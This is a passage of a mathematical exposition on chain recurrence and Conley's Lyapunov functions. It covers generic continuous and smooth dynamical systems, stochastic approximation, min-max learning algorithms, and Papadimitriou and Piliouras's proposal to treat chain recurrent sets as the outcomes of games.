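The height y falls strictly along every path inside the square. But if Alice starts in the centre, Bob can still return her there using only pushes smaller than 0.01. The flow carries her almost to the bottom edge, and Bob pushes her onto it. Since boundary points don't move, he can then push her along the bottom edge to a corner, up the side, and along the top edge to the middle. This distance is 2, so he needs a little over 200 pushes. One last push takes her just below the top edge, and the flow brings her back down to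 the centre.

The complete Lyapunov function is therefore constant. Height is a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases except at the fixed points, but it fails the third condition in Conley's theorem because its values on the boundary fill the whole interval from 0 to 1. Every level contains a state where height is not decreasing, so Bob can cross every level.

That is the only possible failure. Suppose a Lyapunov function V strictly decreases outside some set N, and its values on N contain no interval. From any state outside N, V soon falls below a value it does not take on N. As in the previous section, small enough errors cannot bring Alice back above that value, so no state outside N is chain recurrent.

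Gradient flows of sufficiently smooth functions satisfy this condition. Their fixed points are the points where the gradient is zero, and by Sard's theorem the set of values the function takes there has total length zero. Papadimitriou and Piliouras use the theorem to show that potential games cannot behave like the square. In the square, the boundary points are fixed even though the height slopes as steeply there as anywhere else.

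"Gradient-like" can therefore mean two things. Papadimitriou and Piliouras use it for any system with a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases except at equilibria, which includes the square. In Conley's sense, the gradient-like part of a system is everything outside the chain recurrent set, and the square has no such points.

### Two stricter notions of recurrence

In 1964, before Conley's work, Joseph Auslander defined recurrence directly through Lyapunov functions. A state is *generalised recurrent* if every continuous Lyapunov function is constant along its path. Auslander showed that a single continuous Lyapunov function strictly decreases at all the other states, and no continuous Lyapunov function can strictly decrease at more. The set of generalised recurrent states distinguishes the square from the other two examples.

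| System | Chain recurrent states | Generalised recurrent states | Lyapunov functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum without friction, limited energy | all | all | can vary between paths, never along one |
| Circle with θ′ = 1 − cos θ | all | all | only constants |
| Conley's square | all | the boundary | height falls inside |

Easton's strong chain recurrence, which limits the sum of Bob's pushes, gives the same sets as Auslander's in these three cases. On the circle, one tiny push is enough to bring Alice back. In the square, she loses a definite amount of height before Bob's first push, and his pushes must total at least that much to bring her back.

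The two notions can differ, however. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a circle on which the fixed points form a Cantor set and all other points move in the same direction around it. If the Cantor set has length zero, finitely many intervals of tiny total length cover it, so Bob can push Alice across them with a tiny total error, and every state is strongly chain recurrent. Stretching the circle so that the Cantor set has positive length doesn't change the motion, but Bob's errors must then add up to at least that length, and only the fixed points remain strongly chain recurrent.

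Auslander's set does not depend on the distance, and here it contains only the fixed points. The proof uses a "staircase" function that climbs from 0 to 1 across the Cantor set and is level on every gap. Subtracting the fraction of the circle covered so far gives a function that is continuous on the whole circle and strictly decreases wherever points move. But the staircase rises only on a set of length zero, so it is infinitely steep in places.

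The two notions differ in how steep a Lyapunov function may be. A function is *Lipschitz* if its change between two states is at most a fixed multiple of their distance. In *Existence of Lipschitz continuous Lyapunov functions strict outside the strong chain recurrent set*, Bernardi and Florio (2017) cite a theorem of Fathi and Pageault that a state of a reversible map is strongly chain recurrent if and only if no Lipschitz Lyapunov function falls there. For flows, they construct a single Lipschitz Lyapunov function that falls strictly at every state that is not strongly chain recurrent.

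Like the strong chain recurrent set, Auslander's set can suddenly become much larger after a small change to the system. Bernardi, Florio and Wiseman (2019), in *The generalized recurrent set, explosions and Lyapunov functions*, study this and ask when a system still has a non-constant Lyapunov function after small changes.

### What counts as typical

Slight changes can destroy recurrence in the pendulum and on the circle, so fully recurrent systems might seem rare. Making this precise requires a definition of a "large" set of systems. If finitely many numbers specify a system, a set of systems can be called large when it includes all choices of those numbers outside a set of volume zero. But the set of all continuous maps on a space has infinitely many dimensions and no obvious notion of volume.

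Mathematicians therefore use a topological substitute. A set of systems is *residual* if it contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. A property is *generic*, or typical, if it holds on a residual set. Abdenur and Andersson (2012) explain in *Ergodic theory of generic continuous maps* that this definition works well because the combination of countably many generic properties is also generic, and because a residual set in a complete metric space is always dense.

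But a generic property need not hold with probability one. For each k, the fractions between 0 and 1 can be covered by open intervals of total length at most 1/k. The union of these intervals is open and dense, so the numbers that lie in the union for every k form a residual set. That set has length zero because its length is at most 1/k for every k.

The answer also depends on which systems count as close. In the *C⁰* sense, two maps are close if they send each state to nearly the same place. In the *C¹* sense, their derivatives must also be close. The C⁰ sense allows many more small changes, and typical systems are quite different in the two senses.

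### Typical continuous maps and homeomorphisms

A *homeomorphism* is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Ho (1976), in *On the homeomorphisms which satisfy the Poincaré recurrence theorem*, considered compact manifolds (spaces that look like ordinary n-dimensional space near each point) whose Euler characteristic is not zero, such as the sphere. On these manifolds, the homeomorphisms for which the conclusion of Poincaré's theorem holds are nowhere dense in the C⁰ sense. This means that arbitrarily close to any homeomorphism there is another for which the conclusion fails, and it also fails for every homeomorphism close enough to that one.

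According to Abdenur and Andersson, a 2003 memoir by Ethan Akin, Mike Hurley and Judy Kennedy shows that the *nonwandering set* of a typical, or generic, homeomorphism of a compact manifold is a Cantor set. A state is nonwandering if every neighbourhood of it contains states that later return to that neighbourhood. The memoir also states that the chain recurrent set is typically a Cantor set, but Krupski, Omiljanowski and Ungeheuer write in *Chain recurrent sets of generic mappings on compact spaces* (2013) that the memoir barely sketches the proof. They prove the claim for continuous maps on polyhedra and many other spaces, and show that periodic states are dense in the chain recurrent set.

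Such a set is small in the topological sense because it contains no open region, so the gradient-like part is open and dense. A Cantor set can still have positive volume, but Krupski and colleagues report an earlier theorem that the chain recurrent set of a generic continuous map has volume zero on a wide class of spaces. That theorem concerns all continuous maps, including irreversible ones, rather than homeomorphisms specifically.

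The proof shows why C⁰ changes are so powerful. If a chain of any continuous map returns to its start with tiny errors, a slight change to the map's values can make a small ball around each state of the chain land well inside the ball around the next one. This replaces the chain with a true periodic orbit inside a trapping region, which remains a trapping region for all sufficiently close maps. Another small change, based on a division of the space into tiny cells, breaks the chain recurrent set into pieces about as small as the cells. Because the chain recurrent set cannot suddenly grow, the pieces stay small for all nearby maps. Repeating this for ever smaller cells gives countably many open and dense conditions, and a generic map satisfies all of them.

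The resulting systems have gradient-like motion almost everywhere, but they don't resemble a ball rolling into one of a few bowls. In *Generic homeomorphisms have no smallest attractors* (1995), Hurley proved that for a generic homeomorphism of a compact manifold, every attractor contains a smaller one. A typical homeomorphism therefore has no attractors under the strict definition that Biggar and Papadimitriou use, which requires an attractor to be minimal. Abdenur and Andersson describe the structure as infinitely nested, with repellers inside every attractor and attractors inside every repeller.

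Individual paths can still be orderly. For a generic homeomorphism and a generic starting state, the limit set is an *adding machine*, which works like a mileage counter with infinitely many digits that goes up by one at each step. In base 2, the last digit repeats every 2 steps, the last two digits together every 4, and the last three every 8, but the complete reading never repeats. Similarly, the path cycles through 2 regions, and at a finer scale through 4 smaller regions inside them, and so on.

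Results that measure starting states by volume are similar. *Limit Sets of Typical Homeomorphisms* (2012) shows that for a typical homeomorphism of a compact manifold of at least three dimensions, almost every starting state has a limit set that is a Cantor set of dimension zero and changes continuously with the starting state. Abdenur and Andersson show that for a typical homeomorphism in two or more dimensions, long-run averages along the path exist for almost every starting state. However, two states chosen at random almost surely have different long-run statistics, so no single long-run pattern attracts a positive volume of starting states.

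### Typical smooth maps

A *C¹-diffeomorphism* is a reversible map that has continuous derivatives in both directions. If small changes must keep the derivatives close, full recurrence can survive all of them. Consider the map

(x, y) → (2x + y, x + y)

on the torus, where only the fractional parts of the coordinates matter. It preserves area, stretches by a factor of about 2.618 in one direction, and shrinks by the same factor in another. For each n, it permutes the n² points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/n, so all of these points are periodic. Periodic points are therefore dense, and every state is chain recurrent.

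This map is *structurally stable*, which means that every diffeomorphism close enough to it in the C¹ sense has the same motion up to a continuous change of coordinates. These diffeomorphisms therefore include an open set whose members have only constant complete Lyapunov functions. A C⁰-small change can still create an attractor by making the map contract inside a tiny disc around the fixed point (0, 0). Every state still lands close to where it did before, but the stretching factor at the fixed point drops from 2.618 to below 1, which is a large change in the derivative.

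*Dynamics of C¹-diffeomorphisms* (Crovisier, 2014) surveys the typical case. The diffeomorphisms of a compact connected manifold contain two disjoint open sets whose union is dense. Those in the first set have a trapping region other than the whole space, so their complete Lyapunov functions are not constant. Those in the second have no such region, so by Conley's theorem every state is chain recurrent. Generic members of the second set are also mixing, meaning that the images of any open region eventually overlap any other open region at every later step. The chain recurrent set of a C¹-typical system therefore need not be small, either in topology or in volume.

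Crovisier's survey also divides an open and dense set of diffeomorphisms into two kinds. *Morse–Smale* systems, which most resemble gradient flows, have finitely many periodic orbits, and every other path runs from one of these to another. The rest have a path that leaves a periodic point and later returns to it in a way that persists under small changes, which implies infinitely many periodic orbits and chaotic motion. Some of these chaotic systems also have trapping regions, so a system can be gradient-like in one part of its state space and chaotic in another.

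Bonatti and Crovisier show in *Récurrence et généricité* when chains can be turned into true paths. Under a condition on periodic orbits that typical diffeomorphisms satisfy, if Bob can lead Alice from x to y for every ε, then some arbitrarily small C¹ change to the map creates a true path from x to y. In the circle flow example, adding 0.005 to the speed replaced Bob's push in this way. It follows that for a C¹-generic diffeomorphism the chain recurrent set equals the nonwandering set, and periodic states are dense in it. So if Bob can lead Alice from a state back to itself for every ε, there are periodic states arbitrarily close to that state.

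This result identifies the chain recurrent set but does not limit its size. Bonatti and Crovisier ask whether a typical chain recurrent set that contains an open region must be the whole manifold. They also prove that, among volume-preserving diffeomorphisms of a connected manifold, a C¹-generic one has a path that comes arbitrarily close to every state. This can fail for sufficiently smooth area-preserving maps of surfaces, because small discs of states can keep returning to themselves and never mix with the rest. Even then, every state is chain recurrent by Poincaré's theorem.

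### In what sense nearly every system is gradient-like

For a typical homeomorphism of a compact manifold, in the C⁰ sense, a complete Lyapunov function falls strictly from an open and dense set of starting states. In this sense, nearly every such system is gradient-like. For typical continuous maps on many spaces, those states also have full volume. But it is false that nearly every C¹-diffeomorphism is gradient-like, since the torus map and all diffeomorphisms close enough to it have no gradient-like part. The claim is also false within volume-preserving systems.

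When the chain recurrent set has volume zero, almost every starting state lies outside it, but every path still spends all but a limited number of steps close to it. For any open neighbourhood of the set, a complete Lyapunov function g falls by at least some fixed amount δ > 0 at each step that starts outside the neighbourhood, because the space is compact. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of g, a path can be outside the neighbourhood for at most R/δ steps in total.

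Conley's theorem does not specify how fast the Lyapunov function falls, although the word "gradient" suggests a definite slope. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, prove that for smooth differential equations one can choose this rate in advance. On any compact set of states outside the chain recurrent set, the rate can be any sufficiently smooth negative function.

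The genericity theorems also do not settle what is typical in a narrower family of systems, such as the replicator flows of games. A game with fixed numbers of players and strategies is a finite list of payoffs, and the replicator dynamic assigns one flow to each list. The small changes that create attractors in a typical homeomorphism will usually produce a system outside this family, so the size of the recurrent part in games has to be analyzed separately.

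## Learning with noise and small steps, from 1996 onwards

The replicator dynamic and the gradient flow describe learners who know their exact payoffs or gradients and adjust continuously. Actual learning algorithms move in steps and work from noisy data. Neural network training, for example, usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the training data, so each step carries an error. The error is much like one of Bob's pushes, except that it is random rather than chosen by an adversary. If the steps shrink over time, the errors shrink with them, and the algorithm's path looks more and more like a chain with tiny jumps.

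### Steps that shrink

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced *stochastic approximation* in 1951. A scheme of this kind has the form

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + γₙ(F(xₙ) + Uₙ),

where F(x) is the average direction of movement at state x, Uₙ is noise with mean zero, and γₙ is the step size. In stochastic gradient descent, F is minus the gradient of the loss. The step sizes go to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the algorithm never runs out of room to move. A common choice is γₙ = 1/n.

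The algorithm can be compared with the flow of dx/dt = F(x) by treating the sum of the step sizes as time. With γₙ = 1/n, one unit of time lasts from step n to about step 2.7n. If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, their total effect over that stretch has a variance of about 0.63/n, so the standard deviation is about 0.008 when n is 10,000 and 0.0008 when n is a million. As n grows, the noise cancels out more completely over each unit of time, and the algorithm follows the flow more closely.

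In *Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and chain recurrent flows, with applications*, Benaïm and Hirsch (1996) defined a path X(t) to be an *asymptotic pseudotrajectory* of a flow φ if, for every T > 0, the largest distance between X(t + s) and φˢ(X(t)) for s from 0 to T goes to zero as t grows. Such a path follows the flow more and more closely over any fixed length of time, but it may drift away from every path of the flow because small errors can add up over infinitely many such intervals.

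They proved that if an asymptotic pseudotrajectory stays in a compact region, its limit set is compact, connected, invariant and *internally chain transitive*. The last property means that for any two states x and y in the set, and for every ε and T, an (ε,T)-chain within the set runs from x to y. Equivalently, the flow restricted to the set has no attractor smaller than the whole set.

The word "internally" excludes some sets of chain recurrent states. *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations* (Benaïm, 1996) gives the example of a circle with fixed points at angles 0 and π, where all other points move anticlockwise. Every state is chain recurrent, but the half circle from 0 to π is not internally chain transitive, because Bob can lead Alice from π back to 0 only through the other half. The limit set must be one of the two fixed points or the whole circle.

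In the same paper, Benaïm gives conditions under which the theorem applies to an algorithm. F must be continuous, with exactly one path of the flow through each state, and the algorithm's states must stay bounded. The accumulated noise over any fixed length of clock time must go to zero. For independent noise of bounded variance, this holds if the sum of γₙ² is finite, as it is for γₙ = 1/n. Larger steps such as 1/√n need a stronger limit on how often very large errors occur. The algorithm may also have a systematic error if it goes to zero.

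The proof of chain transitivity builds a chain from the path itself. For any ε and T, the path eventually stays very close to the limit set and follows the flow with an error below ε/3 over stretches of length up to 2T. Given two states x and y in the limit set, the path later comes close to x, and later still to y. The proof cuts the part in between into pieces of length T to 2T and replaces each cut point with a nearby state of the limit set, using x and y themselves at the two ends. The flow then carries the start of each piece to within ε of the start of the next, because moving the start, the path's own error and moving the end each add at most ε/3. The limit set is invariant, so the flow never leaves it between jumps.

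Errors that fade away can still change where a path ends up. Benaïm and Hirsch discuss an example by John Ball, which on the unit circle reads

dθ/dt = cos²θ + h(t),

where h is never negative and goes to zero, but so slowly that its integral is infinite. Without h, every path converges to the top or the bottom of the circle. With h, the angle grows without limit, so the path keeps going round and its limit set is the whole circle, which is not the limit set of any path of the original flow. If h fades exponentially and fast enough, the path does settle at the top or the bottom. Benaïm proves more generally that any bounded, connected, internally chain recurrent set is the limit set for some errors that meet his conditions. Without further assumptions about the errors, the theorem therefore cannot be improved.

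A complete Lyapunov function is constant on every internally chain transitive set. Noise can raise the function temporarily, but the algorithm eventually approaches a single chain component. Benaïm concludes that stochastic gradient descent converges to a critical point (where the gradient is zero) if the loss's critical points are isolated.

Recent papers extend or apply the theorem. *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics* (Goebel and Teel, 2026) proves a version for systems that both flow and jump, with noise in both kinds of motion. *Selection principles for quasi-stationary distributions and reinforcement processes* (2026) applies the theorem to a random process whose state is a probability distribution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version for rules that allow several directions of movement to analyse an algorithm with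 one fast and one slow learning rate.

### Steps of fixed size

Shrinking steps eventually make an algorithm very slow, so practitioners often keep the step size constant. The errors then never vanish, and the theorem of Benaïm and Hirsch does not apply to the original flow. *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2012) shows what still holds in this case, and also covers rules that do not give a flow, such as best-response dynamics.

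They consider a system on a compact space and all systems that differ from it by at most a small amount δ. If A is an attractor and U is a compact neighbourhood that shrinks onto A, then for small enough δ every such system has an attractor close to A, and U shrinks onto that attractor too. Any open region V around the original system's chain recurrent set also contains the chain recurrent set of every such system if δ is small enough.

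Both results depend on the margin of trapping regions, which absorbs small changes to the system as well as Bob's small errors. Because the space is compact, finitely many attractors and their dual repellers are enough to rule out every state outside V, and a small enough change to the system preserves all their margins.

We can apply this to an algorithm with a fixed step by joining its successive states with straight lines. At each moment the path moves in a direction that was correct slightly earlier, so it is a path of a slightly changed system. For every V, the algorithm therefore ends up in V if its step is small enough and any other errors shrink with the step size.

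This guarantee rules nothing out when every state is chain recurrent. For example, suppose one player chooses x to minimise the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The flow dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x moves in circles around the origin. *Gradient descent-ascent*, in which both players take gradient steps of size γ at the same time, multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + γ²) at each step. With γ = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. With steps of 1/n, the distance levels off at about 1.9 times its initial value, so the algorithm approaches a circle. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proposes separate step sizes for x and y that are sometimes negative.

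The same thing happens on a compact space. Hofbauer's *Game Dynamics* considers games like Matching Pennies, where the replicator dynamic moves in closed loops. In two fixed-step versions of the dynamic, every path that starts with both players mixing, but not at the equilibrium, moves out to the boundary.

Even when the chain recurrent set is small, an algorithm with a fixed step can behave quite differently near it than the continuous dynamics do. Under best-response dynamics in Matching Pennies, every path goes to the equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues report that with a fixed step γ, the equilibrium repels nearby states, and the algorithm ends up in a region around it whose radius is of order √γ. Making the step 100 times smaller therefore shrinks the radius only about tenfold. The region contains stable periodic orbits with periods such as 4, 8 and 12, and more of them appear as the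 step shrinks. An attractor can also suddenly lose states, and one that consists entirely of equilibria can turn into one that contains none.

A small step size does not make persistent noise harmless either. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise of constant strength σ to the flow of the game xy. The mean squared distance from the origin grows by 2σ² per unit of time, and the players take infinitely long on average to get closer to the equilibrium than they started. In a second game, where the flow without noise leads straight to the equilibrium, adding noise makes the mean squared distance settle at σ². The players still occasionally wander far away, but they come back. The paper proves similar results for larger classes of games and for algorithms with a constant learning rate.

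### Min-max training that misses every critical point

The game xy is a simple case of *min-max training*, in which an algorithm adjusts x to lower an objective Φ(x, y) and y to raise it. A well-known application is the generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces artificial images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The average direction of movement is

F = (−∂Φ/∂x, ∂Φ/∂y),

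and the critical points of Φ are the points where F is zero.

Researchers have designed many algorithms to avoid the circling in the game xy. *Extra-gradient*, for example, takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step from the original position. Without noise, it spirals into the origin. But the length of the trial step is proportional to γₙ, so as the steps shrink, the measured gradient approaches the gradient at the original position. Extra-gradient and gradient descent-ascent therefore follow the same flow in the long run.

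Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, prove this for five algorithms and many variants. Under standard conditions on noise and step size, each algorithm converges to an internally chain transitive set of their common flow. If it starts near an attractor of this flow and its steps are small enough, it converges to the attractor with probability as close to 1 as desired.

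They then show that such an attractor need not contain any critical point. Their first example changes the game xy slightly:

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴),

where ε is a small positive number. The flow is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³).

The first equation is zero only if y = 0, and the second is then zero only if x = 0, so the origin is the only critical point. Let r be the distance from the origin. Along a path, ½r² changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Since ε is small, each lap is nearly a circle, over which y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. The average rate is therefore about

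ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8),

which is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. Paths from inside spiral outwards and paths from outside spiral inwards, to a periodic orbit with a radius of about 1.15. This orbit is an attractor, and it traps all five algorithms. Along it, Φ rises and falls between about −0.67 and 0.67 twice per lap.

In this process, x keeps swinging between about −1.15 and 1.15. Someone inferring the target from Φ would probably name the critical point at the origin instead. They could also take "min-max" literally and look for the x that minimizes the maximum of Φ over y. That also gives x = 0, since the second player can always obtain at least |x| + ε/4 by choosing y = 1 or y = −1, and can obtain no more than ε/4 when x = 0.

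Conley's theorem gives a function, different from Φ, that falls as the process approaches the orbit. Hsieh and colleagues use such a function in their proof to show that noise is unlikely to drive the algorithm away from the attractor. The periodic orbit is therefore a goal of the process under the goal criterion, although neither player is trying to reach it. In gradient descent on a single loss, by contrast, the loss itself falls along the flow, so its critical points show where the process can settle.

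In a second example, Φ has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable periodic orbit surrounds it, and an attracting orbit lies further out. Algorithms that start outside the unstable orbit miss the solution, and noise can drive out those that start inside. Hsieh and colleagues also ran algorithms with a constant step size on both examples, and these stayed near the attracting orbits. Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes, reached the origin in the first example. But y is supposed to maximise Φ, and when x = 0, Φ has a local minimum at y = 0. All these examples have only two parameters, and the paper leaves open whether such orbits occur when people train large networks.

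In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) construct a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs. Its first-order Nash equilibria, the points where neither player can gain to first order by a small change, form a loop and one separate point. They prove that no continuous, deterministic learning rule that stays put at each of these equilibria can make the whole set a stable attractor for every starting state.

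## Chain recurrent sets proposed as the outcome of a game, 2016 to 2018

In several of the games described so far, players who keep adjusting their strategies do not reach the Nash equilibrium. This contradicts an informal defence of the equilibrium, that such players will eventually get there. The replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium of Matching Pennies and spirals away from the equilibrium of Shapley's game. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras blame the equilibrium concept for such failures, and write that many researchers tacitly blamed the learning rules. They argue that if a game is a thought experiment about behaviour, its outcome should be whatever the behaviour leads to.

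Papadimitriou and Piliouras first proposed the chain recurrent set as the outcome of a game at a computer science conference in January 2016, and they developed the idea in two papers in 2018. They also objected that a game can have many Nash equilibria, with no agreed way to choose among them, and that finding even one seems to be computationally intractable in general.

They propose pairing a game with a learning rule, usually the replicator dynamic, and counting every chain recurrent state of the resulting system as an outcome. In any game, every path approaches the set of these states.

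### In what sense every game is a potential game

In a potential game under the replicator dynamic, −Φ decreases along every path until the path settles at a fixed point. In any other game, Conley's theorem gives a complete Lyapunov function g that decreases along every path outside the chain recurrent set. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that every game is a "potential" game once chain recurrent sets replace equilibria as the solution.

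They put "potential" in quotation marks in that paper, and g differs from the potential Φ in important ways. Φ depends only on the payoffs, not on the learning rule, and when a player switches strategies, the change in Φ equals that player's gain. Matching Pennies has no such function, and Conley's theorem does not supply one. The function g depends on the learning rule as well as the game, its values have no meaning in terms of payoffs, and it can rank two attractors in an arbitrary order.

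The function −Φ is not always a complete Lyapunov function either. When the two drivers get 1 each for keeping to the same side, Φ equals 1 both when they keep left and when they keep right. These are separate chain components, so a complete Lyapunov function must take different values on them. Adding a small multiple of Conley's g to −Φ produces a complete Lyapunov function.

Games in general therefore resemble potential games only in that some continuous function falls until the system approaches the set that counts as the outcome. Papadimitriou and Piliouras leave open whether this function can be built from quantities with a meaning of their own, such as the players' total payoff, for the replicator dynamic in a general two-player game.

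### Zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium

An equilibrium is *fully mixed* if every player uses every strategy with positive probability. Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that if a two-player zero-sum game has such an equilibrium, the whole strategy space is a single chain component of the replicator dynamic.

The proof measures how far a player's mixed strategy x is from the equilibrium strategy q by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

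D(q‖x) = Σ qₛ ln(qₛ/xₛ),

where the sum runs over the player's strategies s. It is zero when x equals q, and positive otherwise. If q is fully mixed, it goes to infinity as any probability xₛ goes to zero.

Along a path of the replicator dynamic, the sum of the two players' divergences never changes. To see why, note that ln xₛ grows at the rate uₛ − ū, the payoff of s minus the player's average payoff. A player's divergence therefore changes at the rate

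(current average payoff) − (payoff from playing q against the opponent's current mixture).

At a fully mixed equilibrium, each player's strategy makes the opponent indifferent between all replies. If the first player uses their equilibrium strategy q, the first player gets v and the second gets −v, whatever the second player does. The payoffs are also v and −v if the second player uses their equilibrium strategy, whatever the first player does. Adding the two rates gives the sum of the players' current average payoffs minus the sum of their equilibrium payoffs, v − v. Both sums are zero in a zero-sum game.

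In Matching Pennies, let x and y again be the two players' probabilities of heads. The summed divergence is

−½ ln(16 x(1 − x)y(1 − y)),

so the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is constant along each path. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. The product is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. The second player, who wants the coins to differ, shifts towards tails, and the path reaches (0.5, 0.2). The first player follows, which takes the path to (0.2, 0.5). It then goes through (0.5, 0.8) and back to (0.8, 0.5), and the product is 0.04 at each of these points. A lap takes about 7 units of time, during which the first player's expected winnings swing between −0.2 and 0.2 pennies.

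The players never get closer to the equilibrium in the long run, but their average behaviour over a lap matches it exactly. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate 2(2y − 1) and returns to its starting value after each lap, so y averages ½. The same argument applies to x. Papadimitriou and Piliouras object to the common practice of saying, because of such averages, that learning "converges" to equilibrium in zero-sum games. They compare it to saying that the moon converges to the earth.

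With more strategies, the paths need not be closed loops, and a constant divergence does not by itself bring a path back to its start. The proof therefore also uses Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which needs a flow that preserves volume. For each player, pick a reference strategy 0 and describe the mixture by the coordinates

zₛ = ln(xₛ/x₀), which change at the rate uₛ − u₀.

This rate depends only on the other player's strategy, not on the player's own coordinates, so the flow preserves volume in the new coordinates.

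Poincaré's theorem requires a finite volume, but the new coordinates run to infinity. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore consider only states whose summed divergence is at most some number n. These states form a bounded region that no path leaves, so almost every path in it returns arbitrarily close to its start. As n grows, these regions cover all fully mixed states. Since the chain recurrent set is closed, it also contains the boundary and the exceptional states whose paths do not return. The strategy space is connected, so the chain recurrent set has only one component.

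In Matching Pennies, as with the frictionless pendulum, Bob can move Alice gradually from loop to loop. To bring her from (0.8, 0.5) to the equilibrium, a distance of 0.3, he can push her inwards by slightly less than 0.01, let her go round a lap, and push her again. She reaches the equilibrium after 31 pushes, and he can lead her back out in the same way.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras note that the theorem also holds if one player's payoffs are a fixed negative multiple of the other's, and for networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) extends the recurrence result to a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Under these rules, players keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and choose the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty for concentrating on a few strategies.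 One penalty, based on entropy, gives the replicator dynamic.

This result requires the equilibrium to be fully mixed. Without such an equilibrium, the divergence from a suitably chosen equilibrium still falls along every fully mixed path, and strategies that no equilibrium uses die out. But this divergence is infinite on parts of the boundary, so it isn't continuous on the whole space and cannot serve as Conley's g. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, note that the surviving strategies generally do not form a chain component by themselves. A path that starts extremely close to them may move far away before it returns, so small errors can keep bringing other strategies back.

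### Potential games

The second theorem covers *weighted potential games*, in which the potential may count the players' gains at different rates. When player i alone changes strategy,

Φ(after) − Φ(before) = wᵢ(uᵢ(after) − uᵢ(before)),

for some positive weight wᵢ. For these games, Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that the chain recurrent set of the replicator dynamic is exactly its set of fixed points. They call these points equilibria, although they include every pure profile as well as the Nash equilibria.

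The proof starts from the rate at which the potential rises. Suppose player i draws a strategy at random from their current mixture, and let Vᵢ be the variance of its expected payoff against the others. Then

dΦ/dt = Σ wᵢVᵢ.

For the two drivers, this rate is x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² + y(1 − y)(2x − 1)², where x and y are their probabilities of keeping left. The rate is zero only if, for each player, all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. The states where this holds are exactly the fixed points of the replicator dynamic, so −Φ strictly decreases everywhere else.

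That alone is not enough, as Conley's square showed: the values of Φ at the fixed points must also contain no interval. Sard's theorem guarantees this in three steps:

1. Sort the fixed points by which strategies each player uses. There are only finitely many combinations.
2. For each combination, write Φ as a polynomial in the probabilities of the strategies in use. Each player's probabilities add up to 1, so one of them is redundant and can be eliminated. The slope of Φ in each remaining direction is then the difference in Φ between two strategies that the same player uses. At a fixed point these strategies earn the same, so every slope is zero.
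3. By Sard's theorem, the values of a polynomial at points where all its slopes are zero have total length zero. Combining finitely many such sets still gives length zero, which leaves no room for an interval.

The square fails at the second step, because the height changes along its fixed sides. In a potential game, if the height changes along an edge, a player mixing the two strategies there earns more from one of them. The replicator dynamic then moves the player towards the better strategy, so the edge cannot consist of fixed points.

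If Alice starts from a state that is not fixed, Φ therefore soon passes a level that Bob cannot bring her back across. This means that only the fixed points are chain recurrent.

The drivers' game has five fixed points, and each is its own chain component. Φ is 1 at the two conventions, 0 at the two profiles where the drivers choose different sides, and ½ at the mixed equilibrium (½, ½). The two conventions are attractors. Paths lead away from the two mismatched profiles in almost every direction. The mixed equilibrium attracts only the states with x + y = 1, and any deviation from this line sends the drivers towards one of the conventions. Matching Pennies has five fixed points in the same places, so a list of fixed points alone would not distinguish the two games.

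Papadimitriou and Piliouras doubt that the mixed equilibrium should count as an outcome of a coordination game, since players essentially have to start there to end up there. They propose a second requirement, that an outcome should remain stable under small perturbations. Under this requirement, the drivers' game has two outcomes, and every state in Matching Pennies still belongs to an outcome.

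When there are several stable outcomes, Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggest weighting each by the probability that a random starting state leads to it. Take the version in which the drivers get 2 each for both keeping left and 1 each for both keeping right. The curve

x² + xy + y² − 2(x + y) + 1 = 0

separates the two basins of attraction. About 74% of the square lies on the side that leads to keeping left, so a driver can expect about 1.74 on average. The standard measure of how much selfish play costs, the *price of anarchy*, divides the best total payoff by the total payoff at the worst equilibrium. Here the worst is the mixed equilibrium, where each driver gets ⅔, and the ratio is 3. Using the average over starting states instead gives a ratio of only about 1.15.

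### The same game under multiplicative weights

The replicator dynamic is the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size goes to zero, but the two rules behave differently in zero-sum games. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that when a fully mixed equilibrium exists, multiplicative weights moves away from it and towards the boundary. The result covers players with different step sizes, some decreasing step sizes, and other rules in the "regularized leader" family.

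In Matching Pennies, one step of size γ multiplies the first player's odds of heads, x/(1 − x), by e^(2γ(2y − 1)), and the second player's odds, y/(1 − y), by e^(−2γ(2x − 1)). Starting from (0.8, 0.5) with γ = 0.1, the first step leaves x at 0.8 and lowers y to 0.47. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which the replicator dynamic keeps at 0.04, drops to 0.0399. Each player reacts to the other's position at the start of the step, and this delay moves them slightly outwards each time. After a lap of about 70 steps, x peaks again, now at about 0.86.

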